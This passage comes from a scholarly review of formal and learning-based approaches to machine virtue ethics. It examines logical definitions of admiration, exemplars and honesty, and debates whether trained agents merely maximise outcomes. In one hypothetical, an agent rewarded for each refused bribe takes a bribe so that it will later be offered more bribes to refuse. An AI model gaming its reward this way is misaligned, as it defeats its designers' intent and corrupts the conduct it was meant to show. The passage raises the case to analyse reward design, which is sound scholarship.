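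A program called ShadowProver derives conclusions from such formulas. Under one of its rules, an agent that believes certain statements will later believe everything that follows from them. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that people don't reason so thoroughly, but think the rule fits organisations and other deliberate reasoners better.

### The utility of an event

The definition of admiration depends on a number for how good an event's results are. A function μ(*f*, *y*) gives the utility of each fluent *f* at each time *y*. The total utility of event *e* at time *t* is then

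ν(*e*, *t*) = Σ [ Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for fluents that *e* starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for fluents that *e* ends ]

where the outer sum covers every time *y* from *t* + 1 to a horizon *H*. In other words, the program adds up the value of the states that the event starts and subtracts the value of the states that it ends, as far ahead as the horizon.

Suppose a buyer agrees to buy a heater, then asks whether it is new. The seller admits that it is old, and the buyer walks away. The answer starts the state "the buyer is warned", worth 1 a day, and ends the state "a sale is agreed", worth 10 on the first day and nothing afterwards. Over a horizon of *H* days, the utility of this truthful answer is *H* − 10.

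Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of these numbers to future research. An earlier version, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018), calculates the utility of a state by adding up its utility for each agent, as a utilitarian would.

### When does the agent admire someone?

The definition of admiration builds on a psychological model of emotions that is popular with computer scientists. In this model, admiration means approving of someone else's praiseworthy action. Without its markers for time, the logical version is

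admires(*a*, *b*, α) ↔ Θ(*a*) ∧ **B**(*a*, [*a* ≠ *b* ∧ happens(action(*b*, α)) ∧ ν(action(*b*, α)) > 0])

Agent *a* admires *b*'s action α if *a* is pleased and believes that *b* is someone else, that *b* did α, and that α had positive total utility. The researchers use the symbol Θ for being pleased but leave it undefined. If Θ is always true, the agent admires every act by others that it believes to be beneficial.

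The outcome test is the condition ν > 0, which replaces "praiseworthy". Whether an observer can admire the heater seller's honesty therefore depends on how far ahead the observer looks, even though the seller does the same thing for the same reason. The answer has a utility of −5 when the observer looks five days ahead, which rules out admiration, and +10 at twenty days, which allows it.

The test for admiration does not include reasons for acting, although the calculus has an operator for intention. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the same laboratory's model of the doctrine of double effect, a principle for acts with both good and bad effects. In that model, an agent may act only if it intends the good effects and none of the bad ones. The researchers could therefore have included motives in the test for admiration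 too.

The test also doesn't depend on whether the admired person told the truth or could have done better. A clerk who soothes rejected applicants by falsely blaming a shortage of permits would pass if his letters left people happier on balance. A lifeguard who saves one swimmer when she could easily have saved ten also passes, because one rescue has positive utility.

Without the outcome test, the agent would admire whatever pleased it. In Zagzebski's theory, reflection and criticism prevent this, and a program needs a substitute for them. Total utility is a simple one, but someone has to decide which results are good before the agent can admire anyone.

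### Once an exemplar, always an exemplar

An agent *e* becomes an exemplar for a learner *l* if *l* admires it often enough:

Exemplar(*e*, *l*) ↔ ∃≥ⁿ*t* ∃α holds(admires(*l*, *e*, α), *t*)

This means that there are at least *n* times at which *l* admires *e* for some action. The preprint uses a symbol that usually means "exactly *n*", but the text reads "n times or more". If the condition were exactly *n*, an exemplar would lose its status the next time it did something admirable.

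Requiring several occasions is sensible, since anyone can do one good deed by luck. But the formula counts times rather than separate deeds, so a learner who kept admiring a single rescue might eventually reach *n*.

A more serious problem is that exemplars can't lose their status. Zagzebski and Govindarajulu et al. both expect people to revise their views about who is an exemplar. But the formula counts all past admiration and doesn't specify when someone is an exemplar. A charity's treasurer who has been admired *n* times remains an exemplar even after people discover that she stole the money.

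Defining contempt might have helped here. Contempt is central to Zagzebski's theory, alongside admiration, according to *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, Birondo's (2017) review of her later book. Govindarajulu and colleagues mention contempt but don't define it, so the theft never counts against the treasurer.

### Learning from two conversations

A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ that links a type of situation to a type of action. An agent has the trait if it performs actions of type α in at least *m* situations and σ is a generalisation of those situations.

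The program can generalise by anti-unification, which keeps what several expressions have in common and replaces the differences with a variable. From *hungry(jack)* and *hungry(jill)* it gets *hungry(x)*. The researchers' example for honesty starts with two observations:

talkingWith(jack) → Honesty

talkingWith(jill) → Honesty

The generalisation is

∀*x* talkingWith(*x*) → Honesty

or "be honest whoever you are talking to". Govindarajulu and colleagues point out that people often learn virtues from one or a few examples, or from instruction, whereas successful methods such as deep learning need many.

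Generalising also fills the gap that left Svegliato and colleagues' planner without a policy. If an exemplar refused £20 and £50, the program can learn to refuse any amount £*x*, including £500, which no exemplar was offered.

But the program can still pick up the wrong feature of a good example, as a copying network can. Suppose an exemplary clerk refuses an envelope of cash in one case and a gold watch in another, and the programmer's descriptions record that both gifts were valuable and offered on a Tuesday. Anti-unification keeps everything the two cases share, so the agent learns to refuse valuable gifts on Tuesdays. Someone who already understood bribery would know that the day is irrelevant and leave it out.

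### Three refusals and three hundred bribes

The definition of a trait doesn't limit how often the agent can act differently. With *m* = 3, a clerk who refuses three bribes and accepts three hundred has both the trait of refusing bribes and the trait of accepting them. This fits badly with the researchers' motivation. They were interested in virtue because robots with stable and consistent traits might be easier for people to understand.

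Their May 2018 version was better in this respect. It required the agent to have alternatives and to choose the same type of action in a large fraction of the situations, so three refusals out of 303 would not have been enough. (That version prints the fraction as much greater than 1, presumably by mistake.)

Once the learner has an exemplar, two formulas govern what it copies:

LearnTrait(*l*, τ, *t*) ↔ ∃*e* [Exemplar(*e*, *l*) ∧ **B**(*l*, *t*, **Trait**(τ, *e*))]

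LearnTrait(*l*, ⟨σ, α⟩, *t*) → (σ → happens(action(*l*, α), *t*))

Under these formulas, the learner acquires every trait it believes one of its exemplars has, and performs action α whenever situation σ arises. If it admires a surgeon for saving lives and notices that she is rude to nurses, it will become rude to nurses too. BridgeWorld's agents similarly copied an exemplar's honesty score along with the traits that had earned the exemplar its high total. Zagzebski's definition avoids this problem because a virtue must be a trait we admire in the exemplar.

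Copying everything can also lead to a contradiction. A learner that admired the clerk with three refusals would have to both refuse and accept the next bribe. If its premises also included the rule that nobody can do both, they would contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion would then follow.

### The honest seller

Govindarajulu and colleagues extended ShadowProver to handle these definitions and ran one small simulation of a marketplace, in which sellers can describe their goods truthfully or falsely:

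1. Agent *a* has two items, one new and one old. When asked about them, it describes both accurately.
2. Agent *d* observes these answers. The researchers also supply *d*'s beliefs about *a*'s state of mind.
3. The prover derives a trait for *d*, which the researchers call a form of honesty.
4. Someone asks *d* about a third item, and *d* answers accurately.

The prover produced the answer in 3.6 seconds. This shows that the definitions are precise enough for a program to use, which many people doubted was possible for virtue ethics. The agent also learned from two observations and applied what it learned to an item it had not seen before.

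But the simulation didn't test admiration, because the input already included the statement that *d* considers *a* an exemplar. The prover didn't have to derive whether *a*'s answers deserved admiration or count how many of them *d* had admired. It also didn't have to select between an honest seller and a dishonest one, which would have been a natural test of the theory.

### Honesty with a condition attached

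The trait that *d* learns is

⟨**B**(*d*, *t*, holds(*x*, *t*) ∧ ν(utter(*x*), *t*) > 0), utter(*x*)⟩

If *d* believes that *x* is true and that saying *x* has positive total utility, *d* says *x*. The system therefore uses the outcome test both when a learner decides whom to admire and when it decides whether to tell the truth.

The trait in the May 2018 version had no such condition:

⟨holds(*x*, *t*), happens(utter(*x*), *t*)⟩

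That agent always states the true condition of an item. Taken literally, it can't follow this rule if it doesn't know the item's condition, so adding belief was an improvement. Adding belief also helps the agent meet a modest version of Aristotle's knowledge condition, since what it says now depends on what it believes. The utility condition, however, makes it harder to meet his requirement that a virtuous person choose the act for its own sake.

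If *d* were selling the old heater, the effect of the two versions would be as follows:

| Horizon | Utility of telling the truth | Can an observer admire it? | Does the December trait require it? | Does the May trait require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| 20 days | +10 | Yes, if pleased | Yes | Yes |

The third column uses the December definition of admiration. The May definition is stricter because it also rules out any act that starts a state with negative utility. Under the May definition, if the news disappointed the buyer even slightly, nobody could admire the seller for sharing it at either horizon. The May agent would therefore tell a painful truth that it could not admire others for telling.

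When the truth is too costly, the December trait doesn't apply, so *d* is free to lie or say nothing unless another rule prevents it. The trait also doesn't depend on *d* being asked, so taken literally, it would make *d* announce every useful truth it believed.

One could defend the utility condition as tact in some cases. For example, an honest clerk might reasonably not list the faults in a grieving applicant's kitchen. But the condition depends on total utility, so a seller's lost profit can excuse silence as easily as a widow's grief can, whereas a tactful person would treat these reasons differently.

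### Virtue by headcount

The last two definitions answer the questions with which Govindarajulu and colleagues began: when an agent is virtuous, and what a virtue is. A virtuous agent *s* is one that at least *n* agents regard as an exemplar:

V*ₙ*(*s*) ↔ ∃≥ⁿ*a*: Exemplar(*s*, *a*)

A virtue τ is a trait that enough agents have:

G*ₙ*(τ) ↔ ∃≥ⁿ*a*: **Trait**(τ, *a*)

The text defines a virtue as a trait of at least *n* virtuous agents, but the printed formula leaves out the condition that the agents be virtuous. Under the formula, bribe-taking is a virtue if *n* clerks take bribes. Requiring each of the *n* agents to satisfy V*ₙ* would make the formula match the text. Even then, drinking tea would be a virtue if *n* virtuous agents regularly did it.

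Whether someone is virtuous also depends on how many others could admire them. If *n* is 10, nobody in a village of ten people can be virtuous, because agents can't admire themselves and so each villager has at most nine admirers. An honest clerk whose refusals displease all his colleagues has no admirers, so he isn't virtuous by this definition either.

Zagzebski's theory also depends on whom people admire, but she doesn't decide who is good by counting admirers. In her 2013 article, she discusses a group whose members routinely point to brutal, greedy and envious people when they say "good person". She argues that such a group would mean something different by "good", so its admiration wouldn't turn greed into a virtue in our sense.

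Deleting these two definitions would not change what the agent does, because the learning formulas refer to exemplars and traits but not to virtuous people or virtues. A learner can therefore copy someone no one else admires.

### Loving what is good

Govindarajulu and colleagues also considered a rival account by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which they call ingenious. On his view, virtue consists in loving good things and hating evil ones. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, presents a simplified form. It starts with the claims that pleasure is good and pain is evil, and then evaluates pleasures and pains that are about other things:

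| | About something good | About something evil |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | good | evil |
| Pain | evil | good |

The account is recursive, so its rules also apply to their own results. If Ann enjoys her success, her pleasure is good. If her pleasure pains Ben, his envy is evil. If Carl enjoys watching Ben suffer from envy, Carl's pleasure is evil too, because it is taken in something evil. Computer scientists like such definitions because a few rules can handle a chain of any length.

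Hiller objects that the rules overlap. A friend's sympathetic pain is good because it is about something evil, but also evil because it is pain. Hurka accepts both verdicts and points out that people sometimes hide their troubles to spare their friends the pain of sympathy. Hiller suggests applying the two starting claims only to pleasures and pains that are not about other pleasures or pains, so that no state gets two verdicts.

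Govindarajulu and colleagues think such problems can be fixed, but they set Hurka's account aside because they suspect it misses central aspects of virtue and they don't see how to automate it. They also want proof that it differs from formal versions of consequentialism, which start from good and bad states of affairs too.

That last objection applies at least as much to their own definition of admiration, which starts from the utility of states. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka (2010) presents his account mainly within a consequentialist framework, though he says it can be extended to include duties. But he separates the value of a motive from the value of its results. In his example, a prosecutor takes a criminal to court out of personal malice. The prosecution may be right by consequentialist standards because it prevents further crimes, but the motive is still vicious.

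Govindarajulu and colleagues' agent could admire this prosecutor because his act has positive utility, but on Hurka's account his malice would count against him. The objection about automation doesn't seem decisive either, because the calculus already has an operator for desire. A programmer could use it to express that the prosecutor wants the defendant to suffer, though deciding whether he wants this for its own sake would be harder.

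### A better prover, the same account of virtue

The laboratory's December 2019 paper explains how ShadowProver works but doesn't add to the account of virtue. It addresses the problem that beliefs don't follow the usual rules of substitution. Suppose the clerk believes that the man at his desk is honest, and the man is the mayor's brother. It doesn't follow that the clerk believes the mayor's brother is honest, because he may not know who the man is. A prover that treated beliefs like ordinary facts could mistakenly draw that conclusion.

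ShadowProver avoids this by hiding the contents of beliefs:

1. It replaces each statement about a mental state or an obligation with a single symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can be changed.
2. It gives the result to an ordinary logic prover.
3. If that prover finds no proof, the program uses its rules for beliefs and obligations to derive new statements from the original ones.
4. It repeats the process until it finds a proof or can derive nothing new.

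The laboratory had not yet proved that the method is sound and complete, meaning that it derives only valid conclusions and can derive all of them. Govindarajulu and colleagues also want a prover that can explain its reasoning and find the most ethical action in a situation, as well as check whether a given action is ethical.

### Logics that nobody seems to have tried

Answer set programming would help with exemplars who turn out to be frauds. In this kind of logic programming, a rule can depend on the absence of information. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) gives the general form as

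*H* ← *A*₁, …, *Aₘ*, not *Aₘ*₊₁, …, not *Aₙ*

which means that *H* is true if *A*₁ to *Aₘ* are true and the program can safely assume that the rest are false. For example, a programmer could write

exemplar(*x*) ← admiredOften(*x*), not exposedAsFraud(*x*)

The agent would then treat the treasurer as an exemplar until it learned about the missing money.

Researchers have used answer set programming in machine ethics since at least 2007, when Jean-Gabriel Ganascia modeled ethical rules about lying, work cited in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020). But rules about when lying is permissible don't amount to an honest character, and nobody seems to have published an answer set program that models a virtue.

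There also seem to be no virtuous agents among belief-desire-intention systems, although their structure looks suitable. As *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains, these programs store what an agent believes, what it wants and what it is pursuing as separate kinds of data. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of people as planning agents.

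In such a system, an honest flour seller and a fearful one could both intend to give full measure, one because he wants to deal fairly and the other because he wants to avoid a fine. An observing agent with access to those desires could admire only the honest seller, even while an inspector was still checking both.

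## Do these agents have virtues, or do they only maximise outcomes?

Critics of artificial virtue suspect that it is consequentialism described in new terms. They charge that a system reduces virtue to something else if the virtue is only a means to some quantity or a label for it, and the designer could specify that quantity without knowing what the virtue requires.

Suppose a shop pays its assistants a bonus for each customer who comes back. An assistant who is polite only to earn the bonus treats courtesy as a means. If the manager calls the number of returning customers a "courtesy score", courtesy is just a label for that number. If she instead listens to the assistants and marks each conversation for courtesy, it is harder to argue that courtesy is only a means or a label. She is still giving a score, but she has to know what courtesy is to do so.

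### Three places to look

A quantity can replace virtue in the signal that trains the agent, in the decision the agent makes at run time, or in the measure researchers use to judge it. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who first told the truth to earn sweets may grow up to be honest, so a crude training signal isn't enough to show what the agent has become. An economist who measures honesty by its effect on trade doesn't make people less honest, although her figures show little about their character.

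For systems that do no training, the second column below gives the starting point of their plans or rules.

| System | Training signal | What decides the action | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarini's case classifier | Guarini's own verdicts | Nothing, since it only classifies | Agreement with his verdicts |
| Howard and Muntean's lifeboat network | Labelled examples of human conduct | Nothing, since it only classifies | Correct classification |
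| Stenseke's BridgeWorld | Praise for helping, or the cost saved by refusing | Whether a virtue's value passes a threshold | Death rate |
| Wu and Lin's milk robot | Task reward, adjusted towards what people usually do | A learned policy | Babies hurt or comforted, and speed |
| Tennant and colleagues' players | A moral reward, such as 5 points for cooperating | The highest estimated return in a table | Cooperation, and the size and equality of payoffs |
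| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' civil agent | Individual reward plus weighted scores for norms and praise | The highest estimated return in a table | Whether it learns the policy defined as ethical |
| Singh and colleagues' Craftax agents | Game reward, with a penalty or limit on killing | A learned policy | Game score and killings |
| Sagar's text adventurer | Game reward | Estimated game reward, adjusted for labelled virtues and vices | Labelled virtues and vices, and progress in the game |
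| Vishwanath and Omlin's border officer | Game reward, minus a penalty for departing from the prior | Learned action probabilities | How often it takes the favoured actions |
| Vishwanath and Omlin's *Fog of Love* couple | Points for approaching goals, minus the same kind of penalty | Learned action probabilities | Goals reached |
| Berberich and Diepold's proposal | A reward inferred from exemplars | A policy trained on that reward | None, since nobody built it |
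| Svegliato and colleagues' car | Travel time, and the actions of exemplars | The most valuable plan that uses only exemplars' actions | Task value lost |
| Govindarajulu and colleagues' seller | Utility of the acts it observes | A derived rule with a utility condition | A correct derivation |

Of the systems that anyone has built, only the two classifiers avoid outcomes in every column, and they never have to act.

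But many of the numbers in the table don't measure outcomes. Tennant and colleagues give their kindness reward for cooperating, whatever the outcome. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the officer in the border experiment took the virtuous action more often as the penalty grew, approaching its frequency in the prior. This shows that the officer's behaviour moved closer to the prior, not that it produced good outcomes. So an agent can maximise a number without maximising outcomes, and neither requires it to have a virtue.

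### Outcomes teach, character acts

In his paper on BridgeWorld, Stenseke considers whether his model might be another theory "in disguise", perhaps deontology, because the program contains conditional rules such as attempting a rescue if courage is high enough. He answers that the smallest parts of a neural network, biological or artificial, follow rules strictly, but the behaviour of the whole network does not. This answer defends his original blueprint better than it defends BridgeWorld, where the conditional rules completely describe the agents' behaviour.

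The model might also be consequentialist, because outcomes train the virtues. He replies, as he did about the blueprint, that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. This correctly describes the program, since an agent on a bridge doesn't predict how much praise it will get.

He may even concede too much. Praise in BridgeWorld depends on the kind of act. Others blame an agent for refusing a hopeless rescue even though refusing saves a life, whereas a training signal based on outcomes would have rewarded the refusal. The death rate is the clearest appeal to outcomes in the praise experiments, and only the experimenter sees it.

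However, the reply also applies to the selfish agents, whose low courage is the part of their character that makes them ignore a drowning neighbour. Stenseke grants that these agents become virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximise their selfish behaviour. If selfish and brave agents both act from character, then acting from character can't be what makes the brave ones virtuous.

It also fits the network trained to place advertisements, and almost any other trained policy. It can even be made to fit Tennant and colleagues' players, which store estimates of future reward in tables. Each table has only four states, so after training a programmer could replace its eight estimates with the best move for each state, and the agent would play exactly as before. It would be odd to say that this change had given the agent a character.

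The reply does distinguish BridgeWorld from programs that plan. Svegliato and colleagues' car chooses its route by computing which permitted one is worth most. But consequentialists needn't recommend that kind of calculation. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes consequentialism to be a criterion of rightness (what makes acts right), not a decision procedure (how to choose them). People who try to fall asleep often stay awake, and aiming directly at the best outcome may be self-defeating in the same way. A consequentialist can therefore tell people to act from habit, so an agent that acts from habit may be doing what a consequentialist would recommend.

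Stenseke also says that an artificial agent would be virtuous only if it respected important moral rules and considered the outcomes of its actions, and BridgeWorld's agents don't meet this standard. A generous agent in BridgeWorld gives food to whoever begs, without checking whether the beggar is starving or whether giving the food away will leave the agent itself to starve. Stenseke doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior to its rivals, and he thinks a hybrid of the three theories would be the most attractive option. A partly consequentialist agent is therefore consistent with his view, but he still has to explain what makes its traits virtues.

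### Traits that are good for something

Some philosophers would accept the charge and deny that it matters. Under Robert Adams's motive utilitarianism (1976), a motive is better the more good comes of having it. In his example, an art lover stays too long in the cathedral at Chartres, misses dinner and has to drive in the dark. Leaving earlier would have been slightly better, but a person able to do that would have cared less about the cathedral and enjoyed it less. The art lover's motive is the best one to have even though it sometimes leads to a worse act, and he isn't thinking about utility while he looks at the windows.

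Julia Driver defends a similar view in *Uneasy Virtue*. She counts a character trait as a virtue if it systematically produces more good than harm in the actual world. *Driver's Virtues* (2004), an article about her book, calls this a theory of virtue but not a form of virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* distinguishes the two by what a theory treats as central. Any plausible moral theory includes some account of virtues, but consequentialists define them as traits that yield good consequences, whereas virtue ethicists do not derive them from something else in this way.

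Driver's account suits machines well because it drops the requirements that are hardest for them to meet. She argues that modesty involves underestimating oneself, so a modest person must be ignorant of something. If ignorance can be part of a virtue, an agent may not have to meet Aristotle's requirement that it know what it is doing. A designer could then say that BridgeWorld's agents have real virtues because their traits keep the population alive.

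But this defence also sets a standard that the praised agents' courage may not meet. An agent that attempts every rescue loses as many lives as one that attempts none, so by Driver's standard extreme courage isn't a virtue in BridgeWorld. If the river grew calmer, it could become one without any change in the agent. Honesty probably does better, since true directions prevent starvation and the speaker loses nothing by giving them.

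A researcher who adopts Driver's account should also stop presenting virtue ethics as the alternative to consequentialism, because that account is a consequentialist theory that evaluates traits. Her experiments would have to show that the traits do more good than what they replaced.

### Flourishing is not a by-product

Eudaimonists might object that this comparison is unfair to them. They also explain the virtues in terms of something else, flourishing, and few people call Aristotle a consequentialist for that. On this defence, an e-value is a measurable version of flourishing, and training an agent to raise it is faithful to the eudaimonist tradition.

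The answer depends on how virtue and flourishing are related. Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* describes flourishing, on Aristotle's view, as made up of other good things, such as virtuous traits and friendship. A violinist's phrasing is part of a good performance in this sense, whereas ticket sales are a result that a scandal might also have produced. If honesty is part of flourishing in the same way, no amount of money or applause can make up for its absence.

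One can test an e-type by asking whether an agent could maximise it without having the virtue. With the selfish e-type, an agent clearly could. With praise, it could too if it can fool observers, although BridgeWorld leaves out that possibility. Flourishing in Aristotle's sense would rise only if the agent were actually honest.

Stenseke turned to eudaimonia partly to avoid a circular definition, in which virtues are the traits of virtuous exemplars and exemplars are the people who have virtues. He wanted to use the agent's goal, its e-type, to explain which traits are virtues. If a designer adds honesty to the e-type, the designer can't then use the goal to explain why honesty is a virtue. But without that addition, honesty is at best a reliable way of reaching the goal. Aristotle didn't face this choice in the same form, because he never had to state flourishing as a quantity that a program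 could measure.

### Everything maximises something

A more general defence comes from the debate about "consequentializing", which means restating a rival moral theory as a form of consequentialism. James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to build whatever features of an act the theory treats as morally relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, no amount of other good can outweigh it. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible theory can be restated this way without changing which acts it counts as right or wrong.

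Similarly, a designer can write a reward function for any fixed pattern of behaviour by giving the agent 1 point whenever it follows the pattern and nothing otherwise. The agent then gets the most reward only if it always follows the pattern. This works equally well for an honest clerk and a corrupt one. Since all conduct maximises some reward in this way, the fact that an agent's conduct maximises a reward can't show that it lacks virtue.

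The designer also has to make the moral judgements, because to write the honest clerk's reward she has to know what an honest clerk would do in every situation. She is like the manager who listens to the conversations. She bases the number on her understanding of honesty, rather than defining honesty by the number, so the objection that honesty is reduced to a quantity fixed in advance doesn't apply.

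Rewarding acts instead of results can still go wrong, as with the officer who might attract bribes in order to refuse them. Suppose the clerk agent gets 5 points for each refusal. If it accepts a bribe today, a grateful superior will move it to a busier counter, where applicants will offer it two extra bribes, one tomorrow and one the day after. Accepting loses 5 points now, but refusing the two later bribes gains a discounted 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55, so an agent that maximises its refusals takes the first bribe. An honest person wouldn't, even if it meant they could refuse more bribes later. Rewarding correct conduct every day, including days when nobody offers a bribe, removes the incentive. Tennant and colleagues' kindness agent doesn't have this incentive, because every round offers exactly one chance to cooperate.

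### Does the restatement change the theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives three reasons why people restate theories in this way. Some, including Portmore, hope to find a form of consequentialism that avoids utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. Dreier thinks the two versions differ only in notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar finds it convenient because it lets him apply decision theory to duties when someone must act on incomplete information.

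Programmers are usually in Lazar's position. They use a number because the learning algorithm requires one, and they can do so without believing that the number is what makes an act right. According to the encyclopedia entry, a restated theory can keep all the original verdicts while hiding the explanation for them. Utilitarianism can likewise be restated as a kind of Kantianism, by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. If a reward function were enough to make an agent consequentialist, a similar stipulation would be enough to make it Kantian.

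Brown denies that every theory fits the recipe. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds that everyone ought to maximise, and identifies three kinds of theory that it excludes:

- *Theories that give people different aims.* If each person must avoid violating rights personally, even when someone else will then violate more, you and I should sometimes choose differently between the same two worlds.
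- *Theories that allow moral dilemmas.* If every available act is wrong, none of them can have the best outcome.
- *Theories on which the right choice depends on the other options.* Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. An act that produces 80 units is then right if the best alternative produces 100, and wrong if someone adds an option that produces 120.

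By the first of these tests, Tennant and colleagues' kindness agents aren't consequentialists. Each gets points for its own cooperation, so if only one of two agents could cooperate, each would choose to be the one that does. Some philosophers would still call this consequentialism, with a separate ranking of outcomes for each person. But the agents don't all try to maximise the same good.

A crude version of the golden mean would fail the last test. A donor who always gives the middle amount on a form gives £20 when the choices are £10, £20 and £50, and £50 when they are £20, £50 and £100. No single ranking of the amounts fits both choices, because the first requires £20 to rank above £50 and the second requires the reverse. A reward function can still represent her choices, because the state can record which form she received.

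Dilemmas are harder to represent. A reward function can give every option a very low reward, but if the options are finite, one will still be the best, and an agent that picks it has fully met its training objective. A person who had to break one of two solemn promises might think she had wronged somebody whichever she broke. Svegliato and colleagues' strict definition at least allows for cases where no policy is moral, though they treat this as a fault for the developer to fix.

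### The gangster buys a coffee

Hurley's objection to consequentializing bears directly on Aristotle's test. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A decent customer pays for hers too. Both perform a just action, since they do the kind of thing a just person would do, but only she acts justly, because only she pays for the right reasons. Hurley finds the same distinction in Kant, whose shopkeeper can do what duty requires without doing it from duty.

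This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to restate Aristotle's theory:

1. If the ranking of outcomes ignores people's reasons, the gangster and the customer get the same verdict. The restated theory has lost one of Aristotle's central judgements.
2. If the ranking includes their reasons, the verdicts match again. But Hurley argues that the result is then merely Aristotle's theory over again, and no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

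Ordinary reward functions fall under the first option. They reward an agent for what it does in a given state, and sometimes for the state that follows, so if the gangster and the customer behave identically, they receive the same reward at every step. The 1-point reward for copying an honest clerk can likewise select an agent that always does what an honest clerk would do, but it doesn't distinguish the possible reasons for doing it.

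Many philosophers would reply that an agent's reasons affect how we should judge the agent, not whether the act was right. Hurley disputes this. Even if the reply is correct, it is little help to the builders of virtuous agents, because they claim that the agent itself is virtuous, and a perfect record of right actions would not settle that.

An agent that maximises a reward function may still have virtues, but maximising even a well-designed one doesn't show that it does.

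### An agent with no ulterior motive

Training an agent on a reward doesn't necessarily give it the goal of obtaining reward. Training changes the agent's weights, which then produce its actions. Evolution favoured parents who cared for their children because such parents left more descendants, but a mother who sits up with a sick child isn't trying to spread her genes. Similarly, a network could learn to respond to people's needs because those responses were rewarded in training, without representing the reward itself.

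This is a better defence than saying that character produces the action, because it concerns what the agent is aiming at. It also explains why the training signal alone can't settle the question. Critics who infer that an agent "really wants" praise because it was trained with praise are wrong about many of these programs, including BridgeWorld. There, the running total of praise affects learning and the choice of exemplars, but it plays no part in the decision to dive in.

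But nothing else in the program gives the rescuer a better reason for diving in. Aristotle requires a virtuous person to choose the act for its own sake, and having no ulterior motive isn't enough. A branch that falls on a burglar and stops the burglary has no ulterior motive, but it isn't brave. BridgeWorld's rescuer has numbers for courage and danger, but no representation of the drowning agent's life as something worth saving.

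A more complex network might have an internal feature that represents whether an act would help someone, across situations that otherwise look quite different. If changing only that feature changed what the agent did, that would be some evidence that the agent acted for the right reason, at least by the lower standard that most of these researchers accept. None of the experiments described so far looked inside an agent for such a feature.

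### Virtue as computation done in advance

A recent model gives a mathematical form to the idea that character does the work at run time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as ways to economise on computation. They describe a moral situation as a network of people and other morally relevant entities, with links between those that affect one another. If U(*s*) is the welfare in state *s*, the value of a course of action is

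M = U(*s*₀) + γU(*s*₁) + γ²U(*s*₂) + …

A real agent cannot calculate this in full, so it has to limit its *breadth*, the number of entities and links it represents, and its *depth*, the number of steps it looks ahead. Its *regret* is the difference in value between the best course of action and the one it takes.

In an example about online moderation, a moderator can sanction only two extremists, or also sanction a third person who connects them to more moderate users. Welfare falls as people become more extreme or further apart, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly.

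| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Also sanction the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, because the backlash comes later. The regret is about 0.32.

Kanwal and colleagues place virtue ethics at a depth of zero. The virtuous agent does its computing while it learns, and the resulting policy goes straight from the situation to an action. They say this is efficient when time is very short but sensitive to context. In the example, an experienced moderator who had learned to leave connectors alone would avoid the mistake without looking ahead.

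The model captures why habits are valuable, since a lifeguard who had to work out the consequences of every rescue would often arrive too late. But it makes virtue a shortcut to welfare by definition, because regret compares every strategy with the same fixed welfare function. If sanctioning the connector had scored better in the long run, sanctioning would have been the good habit. Changing the training method would not remove this reduction of virtue to welfare, because it comes from the measure of success.

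Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the theories caricatures and say they aren't arguing for any particular moral values. Even for a caricature, though, a depth of zero leaves out the important role of deliberation. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom deliberates well, and an honest clerk may need to think for an hour about whether a gift is a bribe.

The low breadth is also an assumption about virtue and not a result of the model. Its cost formula is

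cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, and α, β and *p* are constants. At a depth of zero the second term disappears, so an agent could spend its whole budget on breadth and take account of as many people as possible. Kanwal and colleagues nevertheless give virtue ethics the lowest breadth of the five theories they compare. An emergency might shrink the whole budget and force the agent to be both narrow and shallow, but most occasions for honesty or kindness aren't emergencies.

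### Is one number unavoidable?

Ghasemi and Crowley end by asking whether agents can use the social learning, affinities and other ethical mechanisms their roadmap proposes without eventually reducing all moral guidance to a single reward. If this reduction is unavoidable, they suggest, it may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning itself and not just of particular designs.

Standard reinforcement learning agents only maximise outcomes, almost by definition, because their objective is the expected sum of a single reward. Adding an affinity only subtracts a penalty from that sum. Multi-objective methods and hard constraints can avoid reducing virtues to a single reward, since neither has to express honesty as an amount of that reward.

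Even with one number, a large enough weight can work like a strict priority, as in the Public Civility Game. Using more numbers wouldn't help meet Aristotle's condition, because the gangster would score well for both honesty and courtesy if he paid for his coffee and thanked the barista.

Ghasemi and Crowley's design can optimise for an outcome even though part of it is trained for virtue instead. They propose an "orchestrator" with several layers. A guard first blocks anything that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then uses the context to assign the decision either to a policy trained for virtue or to one that maximises good outcomes. They suggest training the router through interaction with other agents, so that the system can optimise for long-term social cooperation.

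The router in this design would learn to use the virtue policy where honesty helped cooperation and the other policy where it didn't. It would do so even if the virtue policy were excellent and had learned honesty without any reward for results. A person who was honest only when it helped cooperation would be using honesty as a means, even if she seemed sincere at the time.

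## Do trained traits hold when incentives, partners or settings change?

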